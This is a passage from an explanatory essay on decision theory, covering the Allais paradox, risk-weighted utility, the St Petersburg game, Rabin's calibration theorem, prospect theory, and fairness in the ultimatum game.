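0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.01 × u($0).

If she also prefers the 10% chance to the 11% chance, then

0.10 × u($5M) + 0.90 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1M) + 0.89 × u($0),

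and subtracting 0.89 × u($0) from both sides gives

0.10 × u($5M) + 0.01 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1M),

which contradicts the earlier result. The contradiction doesn't depend on how much she values either prize or how much she dreads getting nothing.

The table shows where independence fails. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she takes, so independence implies that she should ignore them. If she does, the sure million is the same as the 11% chance, and the gamble is the same as the 10% chance.

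A related pattern, the *common-ratio effect*, arises when experimenters scale down all the chances of winning by the same factor. Someone might prefer $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning multiplied by two thirds, so these preferences also violate independence.

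### How often people choose this way

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies, with about 9,000 observations. Each observation is one person's answers to a pair of Allais questions, and some people answered several pairs. They concluded that the Allais pattern is fragile, because its frequency depends on the size of the prizes, whether anyone actually pays them, and how the experimenter describes and divides up the chances. The "reverse pattern", choosing the gamble and the 11% chance, also violates independence.

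| Experiment | Subjects | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| US students, hypothetical millions | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| The same choices in three steps | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Dutch public, hypothetical millions | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Dutch public, real prizes up to $28 | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Dutch students, real prizes up to $28 | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Real prizes up to $23, chances divided almost evenly | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

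The economist John Conlisk ran the two experiments in the top rows in 1989. In the three-step version, he presented the options as lotteries whose prizes were further lotteries, instead of listing the final chance of each prize. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that, across all the experiments, listing the final chances makes the Allais pattern about 14 percentage points more common.

The bottom row comes from a 2016 study by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, which divides the chances differently from Allais's design. Moving from Allais's sure million to his gamble lowers the chance of winning $1 million by 11 percentage points, adding 10 to the chance of winning $5 million and 1 to the chance of winning nothing. When experimenters divide the chances about evenly between the best and worst prizes, the reverse pattern is usually more common. If subjects were only making mistakes, and were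 equally prone to them in both choices, the two patterns should occur about equally often. So people depart from expected utility systematically, but the direction depends on the design.

Real prizes seem to make the Allais pattern rarer by about 10 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise once the analysis allows for similarities among experiments in the same article. The real prizes were also mostly small. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) raised the stakes and found that departures from expected utility became more common. Expected utility may therefore predict choices over small sums better than choices over the very large ones Allais asked about.

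Researchers also disagree about what causes the pattern. The usual explanation is that people find certainty especially attractive. In laboratory experiments, Stecher et al. (2020) found little or no evidence of this, and better evidence that people are averse to receiving nothing. This aversion can't just be a very low utility for $0, since the algebra above works for any value of u($0). People must be avoiding options that might pay nothing when another option is sure to pay something.

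In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) reexamined 14,909 observations from 143 designs and found that the common-ratio effect also depends systematically on how experimenters set up the choices.

This evidence counts against expected utility as a description of how people choose, but it has less bearing on whether expected utility is the right standard of rationality. Conlisk's three-step version of the Allais problem could support independence, because it makes what the options share easier to see, and most people then comply with independence. But it also makes the overall chances harder to see, and people who show the Allais pattern say they care about those chances.

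### Paying to be left alone

Defenders of independence also argue that people who violate it can lose money for nothing, as in the money pumps for transitivity and completeness. In one of Gustafsson's arguments, given here with illustrative fees, a woman with the Allais preferences holds a ticket that gives her the 11% chance of $1 million if a fair coin lands heads and the gamble if it lands tails. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to swap what she holds for the option she prefers from the same pair, for $2,000. She would pay for the 10% chance of $5 million on heads and for the sure million on tails.

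Before the toss, her ticket gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. If she makes the swaps, her chances stay the same, but she ends up $2,000 poorer in every case. So if the exploiter offers before the toss to leave her alone for $1,000, she accepts, even though she could keep the same ticket for free by refusing every offer.

To conclude that her preferences are irrational, Gustafsson again assumes that she would pay some fee for what she prefers, and that preferences which force her to pay for what she could have kept for free are irrational. He also needs these premises:

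1. She looks ahead by backward induction.
2. *Separability*: after the toss, what she should choose depends only on what she can still get.
3. If two lotteries have the same overall chances but one costs more in every case, she prefers the cheaper one.

Gustafsson points out that even a very cautious person can prefer the cheaper lottery, since the more expensive one is no safer. Most of the dispute is about backward induction and Separability. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of making a series of choices. A *naive* agent picks the best plan without asking whether she will stick to it. If the woman is naive, she may turn down the first offer, intending to refuse the swap too, but then pay $2,000 after the toss. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will do later and treats it as fixed, so she pays the $1,000. A *resolute* agent makes a plan and carries it out even if she would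 rather not when the time comes. If the woman is resolute, she refuses every offer and pays nothing.

The economist Peter Hammond argued in the 1970s and 1980s that only someone who maximises expected utility can look ahead in the sophisticated way and still carry out whatever plan seemed best at the start. Edward McClennen and Mark Machina, who defended preferences that violate independence, replied that agents with such preferences needn't choose in the sophisticated way.

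Resolute choice is harder to defend here than Thornley's policy for agents with incomplete preferences, which never requires an agent to act against a preference. If the coin lands heads, the resolute woman must keep the 11% chance of $1 million when she would rather pay $2,000 to swap it for the 10% chance of $5 million. A defender could say that she has good reason to keep it, since carrying out the plan leaves her better off than if she had paid the $1,000 instead of adopting the plan. Gustafsson answers that her alternative after the toss is no longer to pay the $1,000 but to make the swap, which she prefers.

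She could also make the swap impossible beforehand, just as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the sirens. But she doesn't have this option in the original problem, and if she did, the exploiter could charge her for it.

The disagreement is partly about whether rationality applies to policies or to individual choices. Whatever the results of the coin toss and the draw, the resolute woman ends up $1,000 richer than if she had been sophisticated, so her way of choosing does better as a policy. But if rationality applies to each choice when she makes it, she is irrational after the toss. On its own, the argument rules out only strict reversals like the Allais pattern. To derive the version of independence that the theorem needs, Gustafsson also assumes transitivity and completeness, so anyone who thinks that agents may rationally leave options unranked can reject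 that part of his case.

### Buchak's alternative

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) on which the Allais preferences are rational. In expected utility theory, an agent has utilities and probabilities, and these fix its attitude to risk. Buchak adds a *risk function*, r, for how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better. It never falls as the chance rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If we number the outcomes from worst to best, the *risk-weighted expected utility* of a lottery is

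REU = u(O₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × [u(O₂) − u(O₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × [u(O₃) − u(O₂)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(Oₙ) − u(Oₙ₋₁)]

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², so that a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's utility.

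Suppose this cautious agent assigns utility 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. In Allais's gamble, the worst outcome contributes 0. The agent has a 99% chance of at least $1 million, which adds 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801, and a 10% chance of $5 million, which adds 0.1² × (2 − 1) = 0.01. The total is 0.9901, just below the value of 1 for a sure $1 million.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
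|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Buchak's risk-weighted agent has the Allais preferences, while an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would take the gamble and the 10% chance. Buchak's agent assigns the same utility to winning nothing in all four lotteries, but a small chance of winning nothing matters more in the gamble because of the gamble's other possible outcomes.

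Since this agent has the Allais preferences, the exploiter with the coin can charge it too, unless it is resolute. It will also sometimes refuse free information. Suppose that before it chooses between the sure million and the gamble, someone offers to reveal whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, both options pay $1 million. If it is, the gamble becomes a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the agent will take it over the million. If the agent accepts the information, it therefore faces the same chances of $5 million, $1 million and nothing as in the original gamble. It ranks that gamble below the sure million, so it would pay a little not to be told. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never has a reason to turn down free evidence. Buchak accepts that her agents may pay to avoid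 evidence, and argues that what is rational for forming accurate beliefs can differ from what is rational for getting what one wants.

Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson objected in 2024 that an agent who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting chance decide between them, which Buchak's agent may not be. With r(p) = p², it values a coin toss between utilities 0 and 1 at 0.25, the same as getting 0.25 for certain. But if another coin decides which of these it gets, the result is a 25% chance of 1, a 50% chance of 0.25 and a 25% chance of 0, which it values at 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.1875. The agent therefore prefers either option to letting a coin choose between them. Bottomley and Williamson's alternative theory also departs from expected utility but doesn't have this consequence.

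### Redescribing the outcomes

Another way to defend people with the Allais preferences is to keep the axioms and change the description of the outcomes. Someone who takes the gamble and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain million, and will probably regret it. Someone who takes the 10% chance and draws the same ticket has much less to regret. If these two ways of getting nothing count as different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears.

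If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the sure million beats the gamble only if getting nothing with regret has a utility below −9, which makes it more than nine times as bad as winning $1 million is good. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, any utility below −1 is enough. Regret is therefore a more plausible explanation for choosing the sure million among people who value $5 million only slightly more than $1 million.

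But this defence works for any choices. If we can always add a feature to an outcome, no pattern of preferences violates independence. John Broome answers with the restriction that Gustafsson used in his case for transitivity, which again commits the theory to a view about what people may reasonably care about. Others accept that the axioms exclude nothing and use expected utility to organise what we know about a person's beliefs and desires, but then expected utility is no longer a standard that anyone could fail to meet.

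Schwarz, a philosopher, would prefer to keep the expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function instead, and he notes that Richard Pettigrew has shown how to restate Buchak's theory in this form. But he grants that Mongin and Baccelli may be right when they say, in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), that developing models of regret along these lines would be "utterly unpractical". In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2021), Baccelli and Mongin note that some of the counterexamples that redescription is meant to remove have force against the axioms as standards of rationality as well as descriptions of behaviour.

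Schwarz explains in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* that redescription also undermines the arguments for the axioms. The theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over every lottery built from the outcomes. If one outcome is "nothing, after turning down a certain million", some of these lotteries offer it as a prize to people who never had a certain million to turn down. It isn't clear what such a lottery would be, so an agent may have no preferences about it.

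The sequential argument has a similar problem. If the woman with the coin cares about regret, paying $1,000 to be left alone gets her something she couldn't get for free by refusing every offer. If the coin lands tails, she refuses the certain million offered after the toss, and she then draws ticket 1, she will regret refusing. If she has paid, she won't have had that offer to regret.

Schwarz suggests a repair that considers an agent who cares only about how much money it ends up with, and so not about regret. If a decision rule leads this agent to lose money it could have kept, it is a bad rule for that agent. If the same rule is correct for all agents, whatever they want, it must agree with expected utility in this agent's case, and expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that does. Schwarz presents this as a sketch with many details missing. It depends on the assumption that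 one rule is correct for everyone, and it still needs the premises about looking ahead that defenders of resolute choice reject.

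## Utility as an increasing function of one's own wealth

The four axioms of expected utility theory don't mention money, and someone who cares only about how many herons nest on a lake can satisfy all of them. To get an agent who pursues wealth, as Mill's did, economists also assume that outcomes differ only in the agent's final wealth, leaving out everything else, including other people's wealth. They then assume that utility rises with the agent's wealth, usually at a decreasing rate, so that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich agent than to a poor one.

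### The St Petersburg game

Mathematicians first separated money from its utility because of a puzzle about gambling. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if the first head comes on the first toss, two ducats if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and so on. The first toss contributes ½ × 1 to Paul's expected winnings, the second ¼ × 2 and the third ⅛ × 4, so each contributes half a ducat. The series never ends, so his expected winnings are infinite. Yet the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer remarked in 1728 that no reasonable person would pay even 20 ducats to play.

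Nicolaus Bernoulli had posed a version of the problem in 1713. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738; English translation 1954), answered that Paul should average the utilities of his possible winnings instead of the ducats. He assumed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to its size, and in inverse proportion to what the person already owns. In symbols, du = b × dw/w, which gives

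u(w) = b × log w.

Doubling wealth then adds the same amount of utility whether from 100 ducats to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The game would be worth exactly two ducats to Paul if he owned nothing else, and about six if he owned 1,000 ducats.

Bernoulli knew that his formula had exceptions, but he thought they were rare. For example, a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that gain more than a poorer man would.

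Logarithmic utility resolves the paradox only for the original game. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring it back (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*). If Peter pays e² ducats for heads on the first throw, e⁴ on the second and e⁸ on the third, each throw adds one unit to Paul's expected utility, so the total is infinite. Only an upper limit on utility rules out every such game. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't impose one, because it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. But *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* shows that an agent who also maximises expected utility over infinite lotteries must have a limit on utility.

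The game is also weak evidence for any particular utility function. Cramer calculated that if Paul valued any sum above 2²⁴ ducats, about 16.8 million, the same as 2²⁴ ducats, the game would be worth 13 ducats to him. The arithmetic is the same if Paul values every ducat equally but Peter has only 2²⁴ ducats to pay with. A sensible person might therefore refuse to pay 20 ducats simply because Peter's wealth is finite.

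### What insurance is worth

Insurance is better evidence that utility rises more slowly as wealth grows. An agent is *risk averse* if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payout. For an agent who maximises the expected utility of wealth, this is the same as having a *concave* utility function, one whose graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. An even chance of $50,000 or $150,000 pays $100,000 on average, but its expected utility is the height of the midpoint of the line between the graph's points at $50,000 and $150,000, which is below the utility of a certain $100,000.

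Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has $100,000, and there is a 1% chance that a fire will destroy $50,000 of it. Without insurance, its expected utility is

0.99 × log 100,000 + 0.01 × log 50,000 = log 100,000 − 0.01 × log 2.

If the agent pays a premium P for full insurance, its utility is log(100,000 − P). This equals its expected utility without insurance when 100,000 − P = 100,000 × 2^(−0.01), or about 99,309, so the agent will pay up to about $691. The expected loss is $500, so an insurer who charges $600 makes $100 on average, and the agent is still better off. A millionaire with the same utility function and the same house would pay at most $513, and so would turn down the $600 policy.

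Bernoulli worked out a similar case for a merchant who expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea, when five ships in a hundred are lost and insurance costs 800 rubles. The merchant should insure if he has less than about 5,043 rubles besides the goods. The insurer should take on the risk only if he has at least 14,243 rubles.

In the 1960s, the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt devised the usual measure of how risk averse an agent is at wealth w:

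A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w).

The agent's *marginal utility*, u′(w), is the utility of one more dollar, and u″(w) is the rate at which marginal utility changes as wealth rises. We can't measure aversion to risk by u″ alone, because doubling every utility would double u″ without changing any preference. We therefore use the ratio A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w), which stays the same because u′ doubles too. To avoid a small gamble that neither gains nor loses on average, the agent will pay about ½ × A(w) × the variance of the gamble.

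With logarithmic utility, A(w) is 1/w. An agent with $100,000 will pay about $5 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $1,000, since the variance is 1,000,000. If the stake is 100 times smaller, at $10, the agent will pay only a twentieth of a cent, which is 10,000 times less. An agent like this insures its house but pays almost nothing to avoid small risks.

### Refusing a small bet

Many people do care about small risks and refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, though an agent with logarithmic utility would accept if its wealth exceeded $110. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, showed that any utility function that bends sharply enough to explain this refusal has absurd consequences for larger bets.

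Suppose an agent with concave utility refuses this bet whatever its wealth w. Then

u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10).

The eleven dollars above w are together worth no more than the ten dollars below it, so on average each is worth at most 10/11 as much. Because utility is concave, marginal utility at w + 11 is no higher than the average over the eleven dollars above w, and marginal utility at w − 10 is no lower than the average over the ten dollars below. Marginal utility at w + 11 is therefore at most 10/11 of marginal utility at w − 10. Since this is true at every wealth level, each further $21 of wealth reduces marginal utility to at most 10/11 of its previous value.

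To see how quickly, let one more dollar at the agent's present wealth be worth one unit of utility.

1. The next $21 are worth at most 21 units, the $21 after that at most 21 × 10/11, and so on. However far we go, the total can't exceed 21 × 11 = 231 units.
2. In the other direction, losing $21 costs at least 21 units, losing the next $21 costs at least 21 × 11/10, and so on. Losing $168, which is eight such steps, costs at least 240 units.

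The agent therefore refuses an even chance of losing $168 or gaining any sum, including a trillion dollars. After gaining $1,050, it would value another dollar less than a hundredth as much as it does now.

Rabin's own bound is tighter, at $100. Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022), in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, reduced it to $88 by comparing neighbouring intervals of $11 instead of $21. Some of Rabin's other results are:

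| Even-chance bet the agent refuses at every wealth level | Loss it won't risk for any gain |
|---|---|
| lose $100 or gain $101 | $10,000 |
| lose $100 or gain $105 | $2,000 |
| lose $100 or gain $110 | $1,000 |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | $20,000 |

The agent need not refuse the small bet at every wealth level. If it refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever it has less than $350,000, then with $340,000 it will refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

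The economist Paul Samuelson had come close to this result in 1963. A colleague of his refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, but said he would accept a hundred such bets together. Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet over a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse the hundred, and he concluded that the colleague was wrong to want them. But the hundred bets gain $5,000 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing anything. Rabin drew the opposite conclusion, because on Samuelson's assumptions the colleague would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $200 or gaining $20,000. The colleague's reason for refusing the single bet much more likely had nothing to do with how much he valued money at different levels of wealth.

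### Is the premise true?

Some economists have replied that nobody refuses small bets across such a wide range of wealth. Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, pointed out that experimenters can't test this on one person, because they can't change her wealth that much. They can compare people with different amounts of wealth, but those people may also differ in their attitudes to risk.

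Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, argued that Rabin's paradoxes arise only at levels of risk aversion that people don't have. We can check this with the Arrow-Pratt measure, A(w). To refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, an agent needs an A(w) of at least about 0.0009. If the agent has $300,000, its *relative* risk aversion, A(w) × w, is then at least about 270. Relative risk aversion is 1 with logarithmic utility, and most estimates are below 10. An agent with a plausible level of risk aversion and $300,000 would therefore take the bet.

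This is a good defence of the utility function but not of the theory as a description of people. If people with $300,000 do refuse the bet, Rabin is right that they aren't maximising the expected utility of wealth with any plausible utility function.

There is some evidence that people turn down small favourable bets at widely different levels of wealth. In 2013, Cox, Sadiraj and two colleagues varied wealth by building it into the prizes. They asked 41 German students to choose between a certain sum and an even chance of getting €110 more or €100 less than that sum. Most students preferred the certain sum, whether it was €3,000, €110,000 or any of four amounts in between. An arrangement with a casino gave the students a small chance of actually winning these amounts.

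The estimates of risk aversion are also less reliable than this reply requires. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) examines the standard method, in which economists fit one of two common families of utility functions and allow for some randomness in people's choices. In the paper's example, Anne has a relative risk aversion of 0.8 and Bob has 0.3, but Bob's choices are more random. Offered $10 for certain or an even chance of $4 or $16, Anne takes the safe option 65% of the time and Bob 62%. If all the sums are tripled, the model predicts 69% for Anne and 74% for Bob, so the more risk-averse person now gambles more. An economist who saw only the larger bets would still estimate that Bob was more willing to take risks, even though he chose the safe option more often. Real people don't always switch places like this when the stakes rise, so the estimates will depend on the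 size of the bets the economist studies.

Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, questions whether people believe the stated probabilities. If an agent uses its own probabilities instead, refusing one bet implies only that it will refuse bets that risk at least as much and offer no better ratio of gain to loss. Someone who thinks she has less than a 47.6% chance of winning a coin flip will refuse to risk $10 to win $11 on it, even if every dollar is worth the same to her. Such doubts might explain why people refuse bets with strangers. But if she would refuse the bet on either side of the coin, distrust of the coin can't be the whole reason.

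### Final wealth or winnings

Rabin presented his result as a refutation of expected utility theory. The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics* that Rabin also assumes, without saying so, that the prizes are amounts of final wealth. On that assumption, a $10 loss to someone with $50,000 is just the outcome "$49,990", and her choices at every wealth level must fit a single ranking of such outcomes.

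The axioms also allow prizes other than levels of wealth. If the prizes are gains and losses, then refusing to risk $10 for $11 at every wealth level puts a single constraint on the agent's utility function, rather than a series of constraints that compound. Cox and Sadiraj gave an example of a concave utility function for winnings that makes the agent refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich it is, but accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,700.

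This changes which assumption the evidence counts against. The Allais choices violate independence, so they are a problem for expected utility whatever the prizes are, while refusing small bets is a problem only if we also assume that people care about final wealth.

Cox and Sadiraj note that if an agent's utility depends only on its winnings, the amount it puts into a risky investment doesn't depend on how rich it is, which seems implausible. They suggest letting utility depend on initial wealth and winnings separately. An agent that considers only winnings may also treat the same final wealth differently depending on how it got there. If someone gives it $10 and then takes the $10 back, it counts the second step as a loss, though it is exactly as rich as before.

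In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, Rubinstein (2006) asks whether economists should abandon a model that leads to absurd conclusions, or accept that any model rests on a few assumptions and will fail somewhere. Accepting this is reasonable when utility is modeled as a function of final wealth, if we know where the model fails. The model is a sensible guide to insuring a house, and it implies that we should be almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are small.

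Someone who is offered a bet on a coin toss also faces background risk, since she might lose her job or her savings might shrink. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, proved that with plausible amounts of this risk, no theory can have people avoid small gambles while also taking their background risk into account and always preferring an option that gives them a better chance of reaching every level of wealth. The result covers expected utility and its main rivals. It suggests that people who turn down small bets are looking at each bet on its own.

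### Prospect theory

The best-known theory of this kind is *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. The agent evaluates gains and losses from a *reference point*, usually what it has now. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, which Kahneman and Tversky called *loss aversion*. The agent also replaces probabilities with weights. For a bet that gains G with probability p and otherwise loses L, the value is

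w⁺(p) × u(G) + λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(−L).

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses, u(−L) is negative, and λ measures loss aversion. Estimates of λ vary a lot but are often around 2. If λ is 2, utility is proportional to money and the weights equal the probabilities, then an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 has a value of 0.5 × 11 − 2 × 0.5 × 10 = −4.5, so the agent refuses. It will risk $100 at the same odds to gain anything above $200, so its caution about small bets doesn't imply absurd caution about large ones. With a slightly higher λ, it behaves like Samuelson's colleague, refusing one of his bets but accepting a hundred together, because a hundred will almost certainly produce a gain.

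Probability weights could explain the refusals without any reference point. An agent that weights an even chance of winning at less than 10/21 (about 0.476) will refuse to risk $10 to win $11, even if it cares only about final wealth. Buchak's cautious agent, which weights an even chance at a quarter, refuses for this reason.

Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, tested which explanation was right. They paid 77 students in Rotterdam €10 each to take part, and let two students in each session play one of their choices for real. They first measured how each student weighted probabilities, then offered bets in which the chance of winning was adjusted to cancel out that weighting, so anyone who refused must have had another reason.

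| Choice | Students who took the safe option |
|---|---|
| An even chance of gaining €11 or losing €10 | 88% |
| The same, adjusted for weighting if only final wealth matters (average chance of winning 63%) | 74% |
| The same, adjusted for separate weighting of gains and losses (average chance 52%) | 87% |
| Receive €11, then choose whether to bet on gaining €11 or losing €10 | 78% |
| Receive €1, then choose between €10 and a bet on gaining €21 or nothing | 62% |

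The bet in the second row gains more than €3 on average, but three quarters of the students refused it, so weighting can't explain their refusals if they care only about final wealth. In both of the last two rows, the safe option leaves the student with €11, and the bet leaves her with either €22 or €1. The chance of winning was also the same, about 52% on average. Yet more students played safe when the bad result looked like a loss. A theory in which only final wealth matters can't explain that difference.

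Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of Rabin's paradox. Their experiment shows that the reference point matters, but it seems doubtful that loss aversion explains all caution over small sums. In the last row, 62% of the students played safe when they had nothing to lose, although with so few students this could be chance, and some may have treated the €10 as already theirs. In another experiment, the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury asked 175 people to choose between pairs of lotteries that never involved a loss. About 81% were more cautious than someone who maximised expected winnings.

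Most economists don't regard reference dependence as rational. The student who bets in one of the last two rows and plays safe in the other makes opposite choices between the same two futures. Someone who defends the Allais preferences can at least say that the overall chances differ in a way that matters to her. The student's choices are harder to defend, unless she cares about the feeling of losing money as well as about the money.

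### Whose wealth?

All these agents care only about their own money. Economists have tested that assumption with the *ultimatum game*, which Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, with a stranger. If the stranger accepts, they divide it that way, and if he refuses, both get nothing. If both players care only about their own money, the stranger will accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expects this will offer the smallest amount she can.

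People seldom play this way. In industrial societies, average offers are usually 40 to 50%, and responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time. The refusals are the clearer evidence, because a responder who refuses $2 just loses $2, while a selfish proposer may have good reason to be generous. If responders refuse $2 half the time but always accept $4, the proposer earns $4 on average by offering $2 and $6 by offering $4.

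Most of the early subjects were university students. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported on the game in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers who clear plots in the forest. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Responders varied just as much:

- The Machiguenga refused only one offer out of 21, though many of the offers were low.
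- The Tsimane of Bolivia and the Ache of Paraguay refused none.
- The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused about a quarter of all offers.
- The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half.

Henrich and colleagues found that none of the fifteen societies behaved as the selfish model predicts. Machiguenga responders came close, but Machiguenga proposers still offered much more than they needed to. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together, whereas an individual's wealth, age or sex explained little. In Papua New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts the receiver under an obligation to the giver, which may be why some people turned down generous offers. These findings are a problem for economists who assume that people's tastes don't depend on the institutions around them.

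### Putting fairness into the utility function

None of this requires us to give up maximisation. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike inequality. If I receive x and the other player receives y, my utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The second term is the utility I lose by having less than the other player, and the third is the utility I lose by having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

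Suppose a proposer keeps $8 and offers me $2. If I accept, my utility is 2 − α × (8 − 2) = 2 − 6α. If I refuse, we both get nothing and my utility is 0. So I refuse if α is greater than 1/3. If α is 0.5, accepting gives me −1, so I would rather have nothing. With the same α, I would accept $3, since 3 − 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 1.

The formula also applies to proposers. Giving the other player $1 costs the richer player $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so it raises her utility if β is above 0.5. A selfish agent is the special case in which α and β are both zero. Two numbers per person can therefore account for a wide range of behaviour, and we can estimate them in one game and test them in another.

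But the formula can't explain why some people in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half. With β below 1, someone offered $8 out of $10 gets 8 − 6β, which is always more than 2, so he should accept. The formula also depends only on who ends up with what. In 2003, Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher limited proposers to two possible offers. Responders refused an offer of $2 out of every $10 about 44% of the time when the proposer could have split the money equally, but only about 9% of the time when her only alternative was to keep everything. The payoffs from accepting and refusing were the same in both cases, so responders must also have cared about what the proposer could have done instead.

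### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen's 1977 essay on "rational fools" distinguishes two ways of caring about others, *sympathy* and *commitment*. You act from sympathy if you try to stop someone's torture because knowing about it makes you sick. You act from commitment if knowing about it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you try to stop it because you think torture is wrong. Sen considered sympathy partly egoistic, since the person who acts on it feels better when others do well. In the clearest cases of commitment, someone chooses an act that she believes will leave her worse off than an available alternative.

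In Sen's illustration, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," he says. The second boy replies that his friend has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The reply is sound if the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. But his anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he should.

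A utility function can easily include sympathy by depending on other people's welfare as well as the agent's own wealth. Edgeworth did this when he allowed that a person might count others' happiness at a fraction of his own. Fehr and Schmidt's formula has the same structure, except that it can also represent someone who wants the other player to have less.

Utility can include commitment too, as long as the agent's choices are consistent. We assign a higher number to "the torture stops" than to "the torture continues and I keep my money", without asking how the agent feels about either. Her motive still affects her behaviour, since someone who acts only to relieve her own distress would be just as satisfied with a pill that made her forget the victim, but someone who acts from commitment would refuse it. To predict what each will do, we have to include distress in the first person's outcomes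 and the torture in the second's.

Sen objected that economists use the word "preference" for both what a person chooses and what is good for her. If we define utility by choice, a martyr maximises utility just as a miser does, but we can no longer infer that either is better off for choosing as they did. This matters when economists measure how much people benefit from something by what they will pay for it. Suppose a woman gives $50 to protect a forest that she will never visit and rarely thinks about, because she believes that destroying it would be wrong. That method records a benefit to her of at least $50, although she accepted a cost.

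## What the agent is assumed to know

An agent who wants to protect a forest needs the same kinds of knowledge as one who wants to get rich. The standard theory assumes that both know everything about their decision problem except which state is actual, and that they assign a definite probability to each state.

### Savage's omelette

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of his 1954 book, gives the example of a man who takes over the making of an omelette. There are five good eggs in the bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

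| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

Formally, an act is a function that assigns one outcome to each state. Each row of the table is therefore an act, and two acts with identical rows count as the same act.

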